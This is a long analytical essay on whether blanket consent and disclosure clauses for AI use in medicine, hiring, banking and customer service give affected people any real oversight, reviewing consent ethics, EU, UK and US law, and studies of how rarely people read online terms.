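# Does blanket consent to AI assistance work as oversight? Consent and disclosure clauses in medicine, hiring, banking and customer service

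## What a consent clause does, and what it would need to do to count as oversight

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in dealing with the public often include a consent clause in an intake form, job application, account agreement or website's terms. The clause is a sentence or two by which a person agrees to the use of AI. It might read, "We may use AI tools to assist in providing services." When a patient signs a hospital intake form containing this sentence, the hospital gains an agreement it can point to if anyone later objects. It is less clear what the patient gains, since they still do not know which AI systems the hospital uses and the clause gives them no way to turn one off.

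Similar wording appears in hiring, banking and customer service. Whether it gives people any check on how the systems behave depends on what consent is and how much of what oversight requires a signature can provide.

### Consent, disclosure and oversight

Permissive consent, the kind relevant here, releases other people from duties, as Dougherty explains in *Consent* (2021). A surgeon has a duty not to cut people, for example, and the patient's agreement lifts it. The philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power to turn a trespass into a dinner party "moral magic", and Solove uses the phrase in *Murky Consent* (2024) to explain why companies want consent so much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone doing something to them under a certain description. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has not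 agreed to the same touch for some other purpose. The description determines how much the person has permitted, and one as broad as "AI tools to assist" sets hardly any limits.

Blanket consent is a single agreement, usually given in advance and in general terms, that covers all of an organisation's present and future uses of AI. Specific consent covers one named use, and the organisation asks for it separately, near the time of use. For example, a doctor seeks specific consent by asking the patient before switching on an ambient AI scribe (software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from the recording). Disclosure, or notice, means telling people about the use of AI without asking them to agree.

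Under an opt-out, the organisation uses AI unless the person objects, but silence is weak evidence of agreement. An earlier edition of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two meanings of "presumed consent". The first is that the silent person has in fact agreed, which holds only where a convention makes silence mean yes, as when a patient does not protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe. The second is that the person would have agreed if someone had been able to ask. When a bank posts a notice on its website, no such convention makes a customer's silence mean yes, and the bank could have asked the customer.

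Oversight is the ability to learn what a system does, to judge it, and to stop or change it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. They add that oversight never arises incidentally and that an organisation has to designate people for the role and train them. By that standard, no patient or job applicant oversees the AI system used on them. It is fairer to ask whether a clause gives the affected person (the patient, applicant, borrower or customer on whom the system acts) some of that ability, or at least a way to reach someone who has it.

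*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone who only observes does not qualify, and neither does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Affected people usually have the right intentions, since they have every reason to want mistakes about themselves caught. They lack knowledge and power, so a consent clause would have to provide both to count as oversight.

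### The functions of a clause

The same consent clause can authorise an act, shift liability, inform people, or give them control, and organisations seldom separate these functions. Authorising, which Hurd calls magic, makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person. According to *Money matters* (2024), an article on consent to medical costs, a provider who meets the legal standards for consent reduces its own exposure to liability while giving the patient some control over risk. Consumer contracts often protect the company without giving the customer that control. Solove cites Margaret Jane Radin's work on boilerplate terms, which commonly take away the customer's right to sue or to join a class action.

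Informing people is valuable in itself. Dickert, Eyal and colleagues (2017), in *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research*, list seven functions of consent in medical studies. They put transparency first because it respects people and reduces deceit even when no decision follows. Transparency does not require consent; a health system can announce a study to everyone at once.

Dickert and colleagues also distinguish control from authorisation. A young child who can stay out of a study by refusing has control, but the child's agreement does not authorise anything because the child cannot weigh what is involved. Blanket consent to AI tends to do the reverse, since the adult who signs authorises the hospital's use of AI, at least on paper, but has no control over it.

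### Where these clauses come from

The vocabulary of consent comes from medicine. Under the Hippocratic Oath, physicians were to conceal most things from the patient. Informed consent replaced that ethos during the twentieth century, with landmarks including the Nuremberg Code of research ethics and American case law from the late 1950s onward. It lets one patient without medical expertise veto the judgment of any number of doctors. But the veto applies to particular interventions, and the formal consent procedure is mainly for invasive ones such as surgery. The law does not require that procedure for most care, such as a routine blood draw.

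A hospital's AI clause uses the language of surgical consent but works like a website's terms of service. In the late 1990s American websites began to post privacy notices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed what became known as notice and choice, in which a company publishes its practices and anyone who carries on without opting out counts as having agreed. Contract law had long taken a similar approach to standard forms, which customers can accept or refuse but not negotiate. The contract scholar Brian Bix, whom Solove quotes, holds that real consent is absent from the vast majority of modern contracts and that courts enforce them anyway because commerce needs predictable enforcement. The version most people encounter daily is clickwrap, which lets them accept terms by pressing a button without having to open them.

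The most careful work on consent to things nobody can yet describe comes from biobanking, the storage of tissue and data for future research. *‘It is an entrustment’* (2017), a study of genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, places broad consent between specific consent to a defined study and blanket consent with no restriction on future use. Donors agree once under both broad and blanket consent, but broad consent includes governance of later research. Slides from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) list its components as the initial consent, a process for overseeing and approving later studies, and, where feasible, continuing communication with donors. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* (2017) describes broad consent as consent to governance rather than to the research itself.

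People use the terms "broad consent" and "blanket consent" loosely. *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (2016) reports that some writers use "broad" for the whole range, including blanket consent. In *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* (2022), every informant from Malaysian biobanking called the local model broad consent, but what they described was closer to blanket consent. The distinction matters for AI because oversight in a biobank comes from a committee. The donor's consent refers to that committee and does not replace it, whereas a clause such as "We may use AI tools" doesn't refer to any overseeing body.

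### Five conditions

Sterz and colleagues wrote about professional overseers, but their requirements carry over to the affected person as a test with five conditions:

1. Someone tells the person about the system.
2. The person understands what it does.
3. The person can refuse at tolerable cost.
4. The organisation treats the person differently after a refusal.
5. The refusals or complaints of many people alter the system.

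A person has epistemic access when they are told about the AI and understand what they are told. They are free to choose a course and follow it through when the consequences of refusing are tolerable. They have causal power over their own case when refusing changes how they are treated, and people have causal power over the system when many refusals change it. The sample clauses that follow are all invented.

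It is easiest to check whether a clause tells people that AI is being used. A card at the reception desk does so if it reads "An AI program will record this visit and draft your doctor's note". The hospital's clause does not, because "may" is true whether the hospital runs forty systems or none, and even a patient who studies every word cannot tell whether software had any part in their care. Placement also matters, since a precise sentence behind a small link at the foot of a web page reaches only people who go looking for it.

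Sterz and colleagues hold that overseers need only enough understanding to achieve their aims, which can fall well short of expertise. A job applicant could learn enough from the sentence "Software scores your recorded answers, and recruiters watch only the highest-scoring fifth of interviews." It shows the applicant what is at stake and what to ask about. "We use advanced analytics to enhance the candidate experience" gives the applicant nothing to act on. Even an honest drafter will struggle to write a good notice, because one long enough to explain the risks puts readers off, and a short one leaves out the details where the risks lie. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than twenty-five years, admits that he cannot decide with confidence whether to use a smart doorbell. How well ordinary readers understand such notices is an empirical question with its own literature.

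Consent also depends on how hard it is to refuse. If a clinic writes "If you would rather we did not record, your doctor will take notes by hand and your visit will be no shorter", a patient who refuses faces only a moment's awkwardness. If a bank's terms provide that "continued use of your account constitutes acceptance", a customer can refuse only by moving their salary, mortgage and standing payments to another bank, which may well have the same term. Fear of a penalty can matter even when the penalty isn't real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers patients who fear, without any threat from the doctor, that their care will suffer if they decline a request; many ethicists doubt that such patients agree voluntarily.

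A refusal can also be easy to make because it has no effect. Suppose a loan application has a box marked "I do not want an automated decision". If ticking it sends the file to a loan officer who decides without seeing the software's score, the borrower has changed how the lender handles the case. If the lender computes the score anyway and the officer reads it before approving the result, the tick has changed only the paperwork. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for settings in which the human's actions are "by default not considered", and the second version of the box is an example.

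A clause could meet the earlier conditions for one careful borrower and leave the system unchanged for everyone else. "You may ask for a human agent at any time" is a good promise to a caller, but it fails the last condition, that objections can change the system, if nobody counts the requests. A company could meet that condition with a rule such as "When one caller in ten on any topic asks to leave the chatbot, we withdraw it from that topic until we know why." Gaube and colleagues describe the processes such a rule would need. Their real-time oversight corrects single outputs, while systemic oversight tracks patterns over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Unfairness between groups shows up at the systemic level because no single decision reveals it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and it can also act on the objections of the people affected.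 In their example, a hospital officer uses patients' reports to order that a model be retrained.

Each condition depends on the one before it, so a single failure is enough to stop consent from working as oversight. Suppose that half of the people who would object to a system if they knew about it hear of it, half of those understand it, half of those are in a position to refuse, and the organisation honours half of the refusals. Then one would-be objector in sixteen gets a different result, and if nobody tallies the refusals, the system itself does not change. Improving one condition cannot make up for the failure of another. For example, a clearer notice about a system that nobody can decline leaves people better informed but gives them no new options.

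Complaints are a partial way around this problem. A borrower can contest a rejection without knowing that software produced it, and a diligent investigator may trace the fault to the model. In that case, the lender's inquiry found the fault and would have found it without the consent clause.

### The case for consent, read or unread

Defenders of consent don't have to claim that people read forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a patient who received a simple explanation and could have understood it, but didn't try. Several philosophers hold that her consent is valid because she had the fair opportunity to choose well that she was owed. Solove, a severe critic of privacy consent, doesn't abandon it either, because some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services, and the state would be overriding them if it settled every such question for them. On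 this view, asking someone to sign a clause respects her right to refuse, even if she doesn't read it.

That argument about permission is sound, but it relies on the patient having had something informative to read, such as a plain account of the AI scribe. A patient who ignores "we may use AI tools" has missed very little. Even valid permission only lifts a duty from the hospital, and it doesn't ensure that anyone is watching the system.

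Another defence is that patients may delegate decisions. Many would rather their doctors made certain decisions, and since informed consent is a right and not a duty, they may waive it. A waiver that the patient can take back ("decide for me unless I ask") is easy to reconcile with autonomy. Bioethicists are more wary of a general consent to whatever the physician thinks appropriate, and usually want patients to keep making decisions as they arise. Still, trusting a good doctor to choose the tools is sensible, probably more so than reading the vendor's documentation. If the doctor knows the tool's weaknesses and checks its output, the patient has delegated oversight to someone capable of it.

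Oversight then depends on the delegate. The doctor's checking protects the patient whether or not the patient signed anything, and a doctor who has never learned how the tool fails lacks the expertise that justified the patient's trust. The argument is weaker outside medicine. A recruiter works for the employer and a loan officer for the bank, so an applicant who "delegates" to either has handed the decision to the other party.

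The defence of consent that bears most directly on oversight is that having to ask makes an organisation more careful about its own conduct. Dickert and colleagues treat consent in research as a buffer against error and abuse, partly because participants notice things that investigators missed. For example, someone who reads a trial's exclusion criteria may realise that one applies to them. Public statements also give regulators something to enforce. In its early privacy cases, the FTC treated broken promises in privacy notices as deceptive trade practices, even though hardly anyone had read the notices.

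The more specific a consent request has to be, the more discipline it imposes on the institution. A hospital that needs permission for each named system must keep a list of its systems, describe each in a plain sentence, and make arrangements for patients who decline. With a blanket clause, it can add systems for the next ten years without asking again.

### Whether there is anything definite to agree to

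One objection to all three defences concerns what people are consenting to. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that ordinary consent is definite because it has a purpose, a scope, identifiable responsible parties, a time limit and a real means of withdrawal, and that AI erodes these. In what the paper calls the scope problem, a voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks cannot foresee every sentence a model might later speak in that voice. In the temporality problem, a person can consent in a moment but cannot withdraw that consent in the same way, because data that has shaped a trained model is very hard to remove.

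A patient whose scan passes through a diagnostic program is in a somewhat different position from someone whose data trains a generative system, but blanket clauses raise the same difficulty. "AI tools" covers a spelling checker, a program that ranks patients for intensive care, and whatever the hospital buys next year. The difficulty is greater when the organisation can rewrite the terms. Solove cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally, and likens agreement on that basis to a blank cheque.

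Giannopoulou (2020), in *Algorithmic systems*, draws on work by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale to point out that with machine learning, the company itself may not be able to foresee the model, the processing method or the result. If so, better drafting cannot fix the clause, because the drafter doesn't have the information either. Giannopoulou also draws on Meg Leta Jones and colleagues to describe a gap between legally valid and morally transformative consent. A clause can be legally valid and still leave it unclear what the signer allowed.

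The argument succeeds only against blanket clauses with no governance attached, which describe neither the use nor who will make decisions about it. Many AI uses are definite enough for specific consent. A patient can agree to let one program record one appointment and draft one note that a doctor will check, and a change of purpose would be a reason to ask again. If biobanks are a guide, people can also agree to open-ended uses, since a donor who cannot know the future studies can know who will approve them and under what rules.

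If organisations asked about each use separately, people would get requests from every organisation they deal with, each for several systems. Solove expects this to cause consent fatigue, in which people give each new request less thought than the one before. Some risks also stay the same whatever an individual answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a security breach. Few patients could assess that risk, and the entry suggests that technical and legal safeguards would protect them better than a consent form.

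## What the law counts as consent, notice and a right to refuse

The law already provides some safeguards of that kind, and most of them apply without anyone's agreement. The legal effect of a clause such as "We may use AI tools to assist in providing services" depends on which law applies. It might add a term to a contract, permit a recording or satisfy a duty to give notice, and under some laws it has no effect.

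A clause's effect depends on what the rule behind it requires. Some rules only require an organisation to tell people about the AI. Others require it to ask permission, offer an alternative, explain a decision or have a person review it. A signature helps only where the rule requires permission, and fewer rules do than the wording of intake forms suggests.

### Consent under European data protection law

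A blanket clause will almost always fail the standard for consent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 4 requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The person must be able to refuse or withdraw without suffering for it, which is hard to show when an employer asks a job applicant for consent. The request must identify the organisation and its purpose for using the data. Under Article 7, the request must also be kept separate from other terms, and consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give.

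If a hospital in Munich put the AI sentence in its admission form, between the billing terms and the visiting rules, it would not have valid consent under the GDPR. It might not need consent, though, because consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data. A bank can often rely on the need to perform a contract. A call centre that analyses calls will probably claim a "legitimate interest", which it has to weigh against the callers' interests. Health data needs a further justification, and providing care can be one.

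The effect of a refusal depends on the organisation's legal ground for using personal data. An organisation that relies on consent must stop when the person withdraws it. One that relies on a legitimate interest must stop when the person objects, unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. A customer whose bank relies on their contract has no general right to object. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, considers it unfair to ask for consent while relying on another ground. People who sign such a request believe they have a choice, but the organisation does not intend to honour it.

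### Automated decisions under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the refusal of an online loan application without human involvement. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

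Under the GDPR, explicit consent permits an automated decision. A borrower who ticks "I agree to an automated decision on my loan" can still have a person intervene, give their side and contest the result. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The same protections apply if the lender relies on the contract instead of consent. But a lender relying on consent has to find another way to decide for those who say no.

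Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the regulators' guidance, a lender can't avoid it just by placing an employee between the score and the decision. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice has also treated some credit scores as decisions in themselves. But Article 22 probably doesn't cover a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter who then reads the files properly, even if the ranking strongly influences the recruiter.

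### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, as well as many medical devices. Article 26 requires a deployer (the organisation using the system) to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person whom such a decision seriously harms can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Both rules cover only the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit tools but not software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

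Neither article requires the organisation to ask for agreement, and neither lets the person decline. The Act deals with human oversight separately. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Together, these duties come close to requiring the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. Applicants cannot waive an employer's duties by signing a consent clause.

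Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that employment and credit assessment are among the uses affected. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical force before the new dates. Article 50, which requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, kept its August 2026 date. The omnibus gives extra time for a separate transparency duty, marking AI-generated content.

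According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus also extends the legal basis for using personal data to look for bias in some cases. Individual consent can hinder this kind of oversight. An employer that wants to know whether its software gives lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group needs data about the whole pool. If the people who refuse differ from those who agree, the result may be wrong.

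A second omnibus, proposed by the European Commission, would amend the GDPR. It would recast Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and make it easier to claim that a contract requires one. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

### The United Kingdom's reform

The UK has already made a larger change. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's own copy of Article 22, which had the same three exceptions. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts this among the most significant departures from EU data protection law since Brexit. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework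 built on safeguards.

A British lender that wants software alone to decide ordinary loan applications therefore no longer needs explicit consent or one of the other two exceptions. It must tell applicants about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention when they ask. These duties apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase the new Article 22A adds to the statute. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive categories such as health data, as Slaughter and May note in their account of the regulator's draft guidance, and explicit consent still matters there.

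For an applicant who would have clicked "agree" anyway, the reform changes little, since the useful protections were always the rights to have a human involved and to challenge the decision. An applicant who would have refused has lost more, because the lender no longer has to arrange an alternative. The same Act also requires organisations to have a procedure for data protection complaints from 19 June 2026, a date announced in advance in the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. Organisations must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and look into it. A company could learn from these complaints that many people object to the same system, but the Act does not require it to change the system as a result.

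### Assent by clicking in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so contract law often determines a clause's legal effect there. American courts usually ask whether the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the customer did something that unambiguously showed assent, and the customer need not have read the terms.

Whether online terms bind a user therefore depends heavily on the layout of the screen. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could find only by scrolling below the download button. *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) held that terms linked at the foot of each web page did not bind a shopper who had never had to click the link. *Meyer v. Uber* (2017) held that the terms were binding because Uber's uncluttered registration screen displayed a notice, just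 below the button, that creating an account meant accepting the linked terms. A bank's AI clause has a good chance of binding customers if they accept it through clickwrap, but a poor one if it appears only in a notice they don't have to open.

Companies have a harder time imposing new terms on existing customers. In *Douglas v. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, and the court held that a customer who had no notice of them had not agreed by continuing to use the service. Federal Trade Commission staff warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting terms to permit new uses of data for AI could be unfair or deceptive. A bank that adds an AI clause to an existing account agreement should at least write to its customers about the change.

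A binding clause can commit the customer to arbitration or limit the company's liability, but it does not make a discriminatory lending decision lawful. A customer who accepts the clause may also have made a contract without giving consent under privacy law. Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, accepting "general or broad terms of use" that mix data processing with unrelated matters is not consent, and Colorado's privacy law has a similar provision. This stricter definition applies only where a statute requires consent, and neither state requires it for most uses of AI.

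### Consent to recording

Recording is the main exception, and it matters for AI because note-taking software, video interviews and call analysis all start by capturing speech. Federal law lets one party to a conversation record it without telling the others, unless the purpose is criminal or otherwise wrongful. About a dozen states require all-party consent, meaning everyone taking part must agree. California applies this rule to confidential conversations and to calls involving mobile phones, whether or not those calls are confidential. People there can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a loss.

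A caller can consent to recording by staying on the line after being told about it, without writing or saying anything. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's rule on recording calls to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with Californian clients. The court explained that a firm could comply by telling callers at the outset that it was recording. The company may not record a caller who refuses, but it does not have to continue the call unrecorded, so someone with a frozen bank account may have to accept recording to get help by phone.

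It is less certain how much the caller has agreed to. "This call may be recorded for quality purposes" suggests a supervisor listening to a sample of calls. It is doubtful whether the same words cover an outside vendor whose software transcribes every call, rates the caller's mood and keeps the audio to improve its product. Courts have disagreed about when such a vendor counts as a separate eavesdropper rather than the company's tool. A company has a stronger claim to consent if its announcement discloses the vendor's use of the call, and callers then know what they are agreeing to.

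### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules on automated decisions, which the state's privacy agency adopted under the Consumer Privacy Act, come closer than most American law to a right to refuse. They apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a covered business must give notice when or before it collects the data it will process. The notice must describe how the tool works, what part a human plays and how the business will decide about people who opt out. People can later ask how the tool used their information and what it produced.

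However, the business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. It also does not have to offer the opt-out for some hiring and admissions tools, if they assess only the person's ability to perform and do not unlawfully discriminate. The rules do not apply at all if a person who understands the tool's output reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An applicant whose file goes to such a reviewer may therefore never receive the notice.

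Most businesses will probably offer an appeal rather than an opt-out where they can. An opt-out means running a second process for everyone who asks, including people the software would have approved, whereas only people who were turned down will appeal. An appeal comes after the person has lost the flat or the job, and the reviewer already knows the first decision. But an appeal has one advantage as oversight, because when a reviewer overturns a decision, the business learns that its tool may have made a mistake, which it wouldn't learn if the person had opted out in advance.

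### Colorado's repeal of its 2024 act

Colorado had planned to go further with its 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, which was the country's first comprehensive state AI law, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and health care. Most deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each high-risk system's impact every year, and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general. They also had to tell people about the system before using it, give the main reasons for an adverse decision, and let people correct their data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

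None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and the AI company xAI challenged the act in court. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says xAI's lawsuit could still delay the replacement.

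Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. It covers automated decision tools, meaning software whose output makes or materially influences a decision about a person. Deployers must give notice before using one, but a prominent public posting or a nearby link is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has thirty days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and which data it used. The person can have inaccurate facts corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores", and can obtain human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and not simply default to the software's output.

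The new act contains no opt-out. The older Colorado Privacy Act still lets people opt out of profiling for significant decisions, but it largely excludes job applicants, banks and medical records.

Much of the AI that people meet in hospitals and call centres falls outside the new act too. The act excludes customer service triage and tools that only summarise or draft material for human review. Hospitals and other bodies subject to federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they act as employers or use a tool to decide who qualifies for financial help. Where the exemption applies, they owe patients only a "general notice of use of advanced technologies", which they may include in other notices about patients' rights. A blanket clause such as "We may use AI tools to assist in providing services" would come close to satisfying that duty.

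### How much the draft rules would add

The attorney general's rules will determine what several of the new act's phrases mean. The statute requires a description of the decision but, unlike the 2024 act, does not expressly require the reasons for it. The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore that requirement. A company could not tell a rejected applicant that the decision was based on "internal standards". It would have to name the principal reasons, such as credit score and length of employment, and disclose any score it relied on. A company that could not explain how its tool influenced the decision would be in breach.

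Under the August draft, where feasible, the human reviewer should be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and automated tools may not assist. The company would have to prove that a review was not commercially reasonable, and the rules would presume that a review was commercially reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing.

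Two of the draft's examples show how much the depth of review could vary. In one, a landlord's software counts lease violations against a tenant even though an investigation had cleared her of them. She would get a fresh look at her evidence. In the other, a store refuses a shopper a credit card at the till, and the review might check only that the software worked as intended. If it did, and the shopper's score was below the threshold, the review would end there, without anyone considering whether the threshold was sensible.

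The department revised this text on 6 October, and the rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October. Under the October draft, a tool is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) objected to this presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the hearing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw argues that a careful reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons, and that the presumption therefore penalises accurate tools.

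He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but the applicant cannot know how the reviewer reached the decision. Without some presumption of influence, a company could avoid the act by asserting that its staff would have decided the same way anyway. The draft lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. It seems fair to put that burden on them, since they hold the records.

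### The case for and against the exchange

Supporters see the new act as better targeted. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as shifting the focus from the technology to its outcomes. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that business groups had criticised the earlier act's broad risk-management duties and impact assessments. A company could spend heavily on such paperwork without improving its decisions. The most practical argument is that a narrower law that survives could do more good than the 2024 act, which had protected nobody because a court had blocked it and the attorney general was not going to enforce it.

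The replacement also has strengths. It defines meaningful human review in detail, and the right to learn a tool's name and version could help rejected applicants, or a lawyer acting for several of them, discover that the same product had turned them all down. State discrimination law still applies to developers and deployers. Holland & Knight (2026) note a provision that voids contract terms meant to pass on either party's liability for its own discrimination, so deployers have a continuing financial reason to monitor their software.

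But the 2024 act already included notice, reasons, correction and an appeal. People kept a version of those rights and lost the duties, such as annual assessments, that didn't depend on their involvement. This is a serious loss for oversight because a woman rejected by a hiring tool can correct her employment dates, but she can't tell from her own file that the tool rejects women more often than men. An annual assessment might have revealed that pattern before anyone complained. The 2024 act would not have guaranteed discovery, since assessments can be perfunctory and the attorney general would have seen them only on request, but it did make someone responsible for looking for the problem.

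Enforcement is also thin. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company sixty days to correct a curable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take an additional two-fifths of a full-time post. In October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that many of them would still let deployers avoid responsibility. Businesses have the opposite complaint, and Crenshaw wants the obligations to begin at least a year after the rules are final.

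On balance, the exchange weakened oversight in law. Whether it also did so in practice depends on whether the 2024 act could have taken effect. The legislature could have kept a reduced duty to test for discrimination alongside the individual rights, which would have addressed much of the complaint about paperwork.

### The rules side by side

The table lists what each rule requires of the organisation. "Alternative" means another way to serve or assess someone who declines the AI.

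| Rule and status in December 2026 | Telling | Asking | Alternative | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent, where the organisation relies on it (in force) | Yes | Yes, for each purpose | Must stop on withdrawal, and refusal must not cause detriment | No | No |
| GDPR Article 22, solely automated decisions (in force) | Yes | Only if consent is the ground | Only if consent is the ground | Information about the logic | Yes, by a person |
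| EU AI Act, listed high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | No | No | Yes, for seriously harmful decisions | No individual right, but the deployer must assign trained overseers |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D (in force) | Yes | Sometimes, for sensitive data | No | Information about the decision | Yes, by a person |
| US contract assent (in force) | Conspicuous notice of the terms | A click or similar act | No | No | No |
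| All-party recording consent (in force in about a dozen US states) | Yes | Yes, though staying on the line can count | No, but no recording after a refusal | No | No |
| California automated-decision rules (from January 2027) | Yes, before use | No | Opt-out, unless an appeal or another exception applies | On request | If the business chooses the appeal |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed before taking effect) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, if technically feasible |
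| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Yes, by public posting if preferred | No | No | The tool's role; draft rules add principal reasons | If commercially reasonable |

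## Whether people read, understand and refuse

Every rule in the table requires an organisation to tell people something, which helps only those who read the notice, understand it and can act on it. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly on websites and in phone apps, where software can log every click. Most of the studies concern privacy policies, software licences and cookie banners, so their findings may not hold for an AI clause at a hospital or a bank.

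### How many people open the terms

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) report the best-known experiment in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*. They invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could open the privacy policy or accept it unseen with a "quick join" button, which 74% used. Everyone then had to pass through a page showing the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read at an average adult speed. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the page, and half spent no more than 14 seconds.

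The researchers had planted two clauses in the terms. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses. Those who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the page than those who agreed.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022) with 500 Americans aged 50 and over from a paid survey panel. Almost 78% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The 112 people who did open it spent an average of 70 seconds on a document of 7,727 words. The terms of service now required users to hand over a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery, and 83% accepted them. Four people mentioned the kidney when the researchers asked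 about concerns.

The privacy policy also contained a more plausible clause, close to what a job applicant or borrower might face. It said that NameDrop might share data with companies whose products assess people's eligibility for jobs, bank loans and university places, and that the company would not be liable for the results. Only 43 of the 500 participants raised any concern about privacy or data, mostly in general terms.

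The researchers infer that the other 496 people probably did not notice the kidney clause. That is a little too strong, because some of the 83 people who rejected the terms may have seen the clause without writing about it. The timings are better evidence, since 72% of participants spent a minute or less on the terms, and nobody can read 4,741 words in a minute.

Participants in the same survey said they had spent an average of more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they signed up. People may well read Facebook's policy more closely than NameDrop's, but probably not by that much. Surveys in which people report their own reading therefore deserve less weight than studies that time it.

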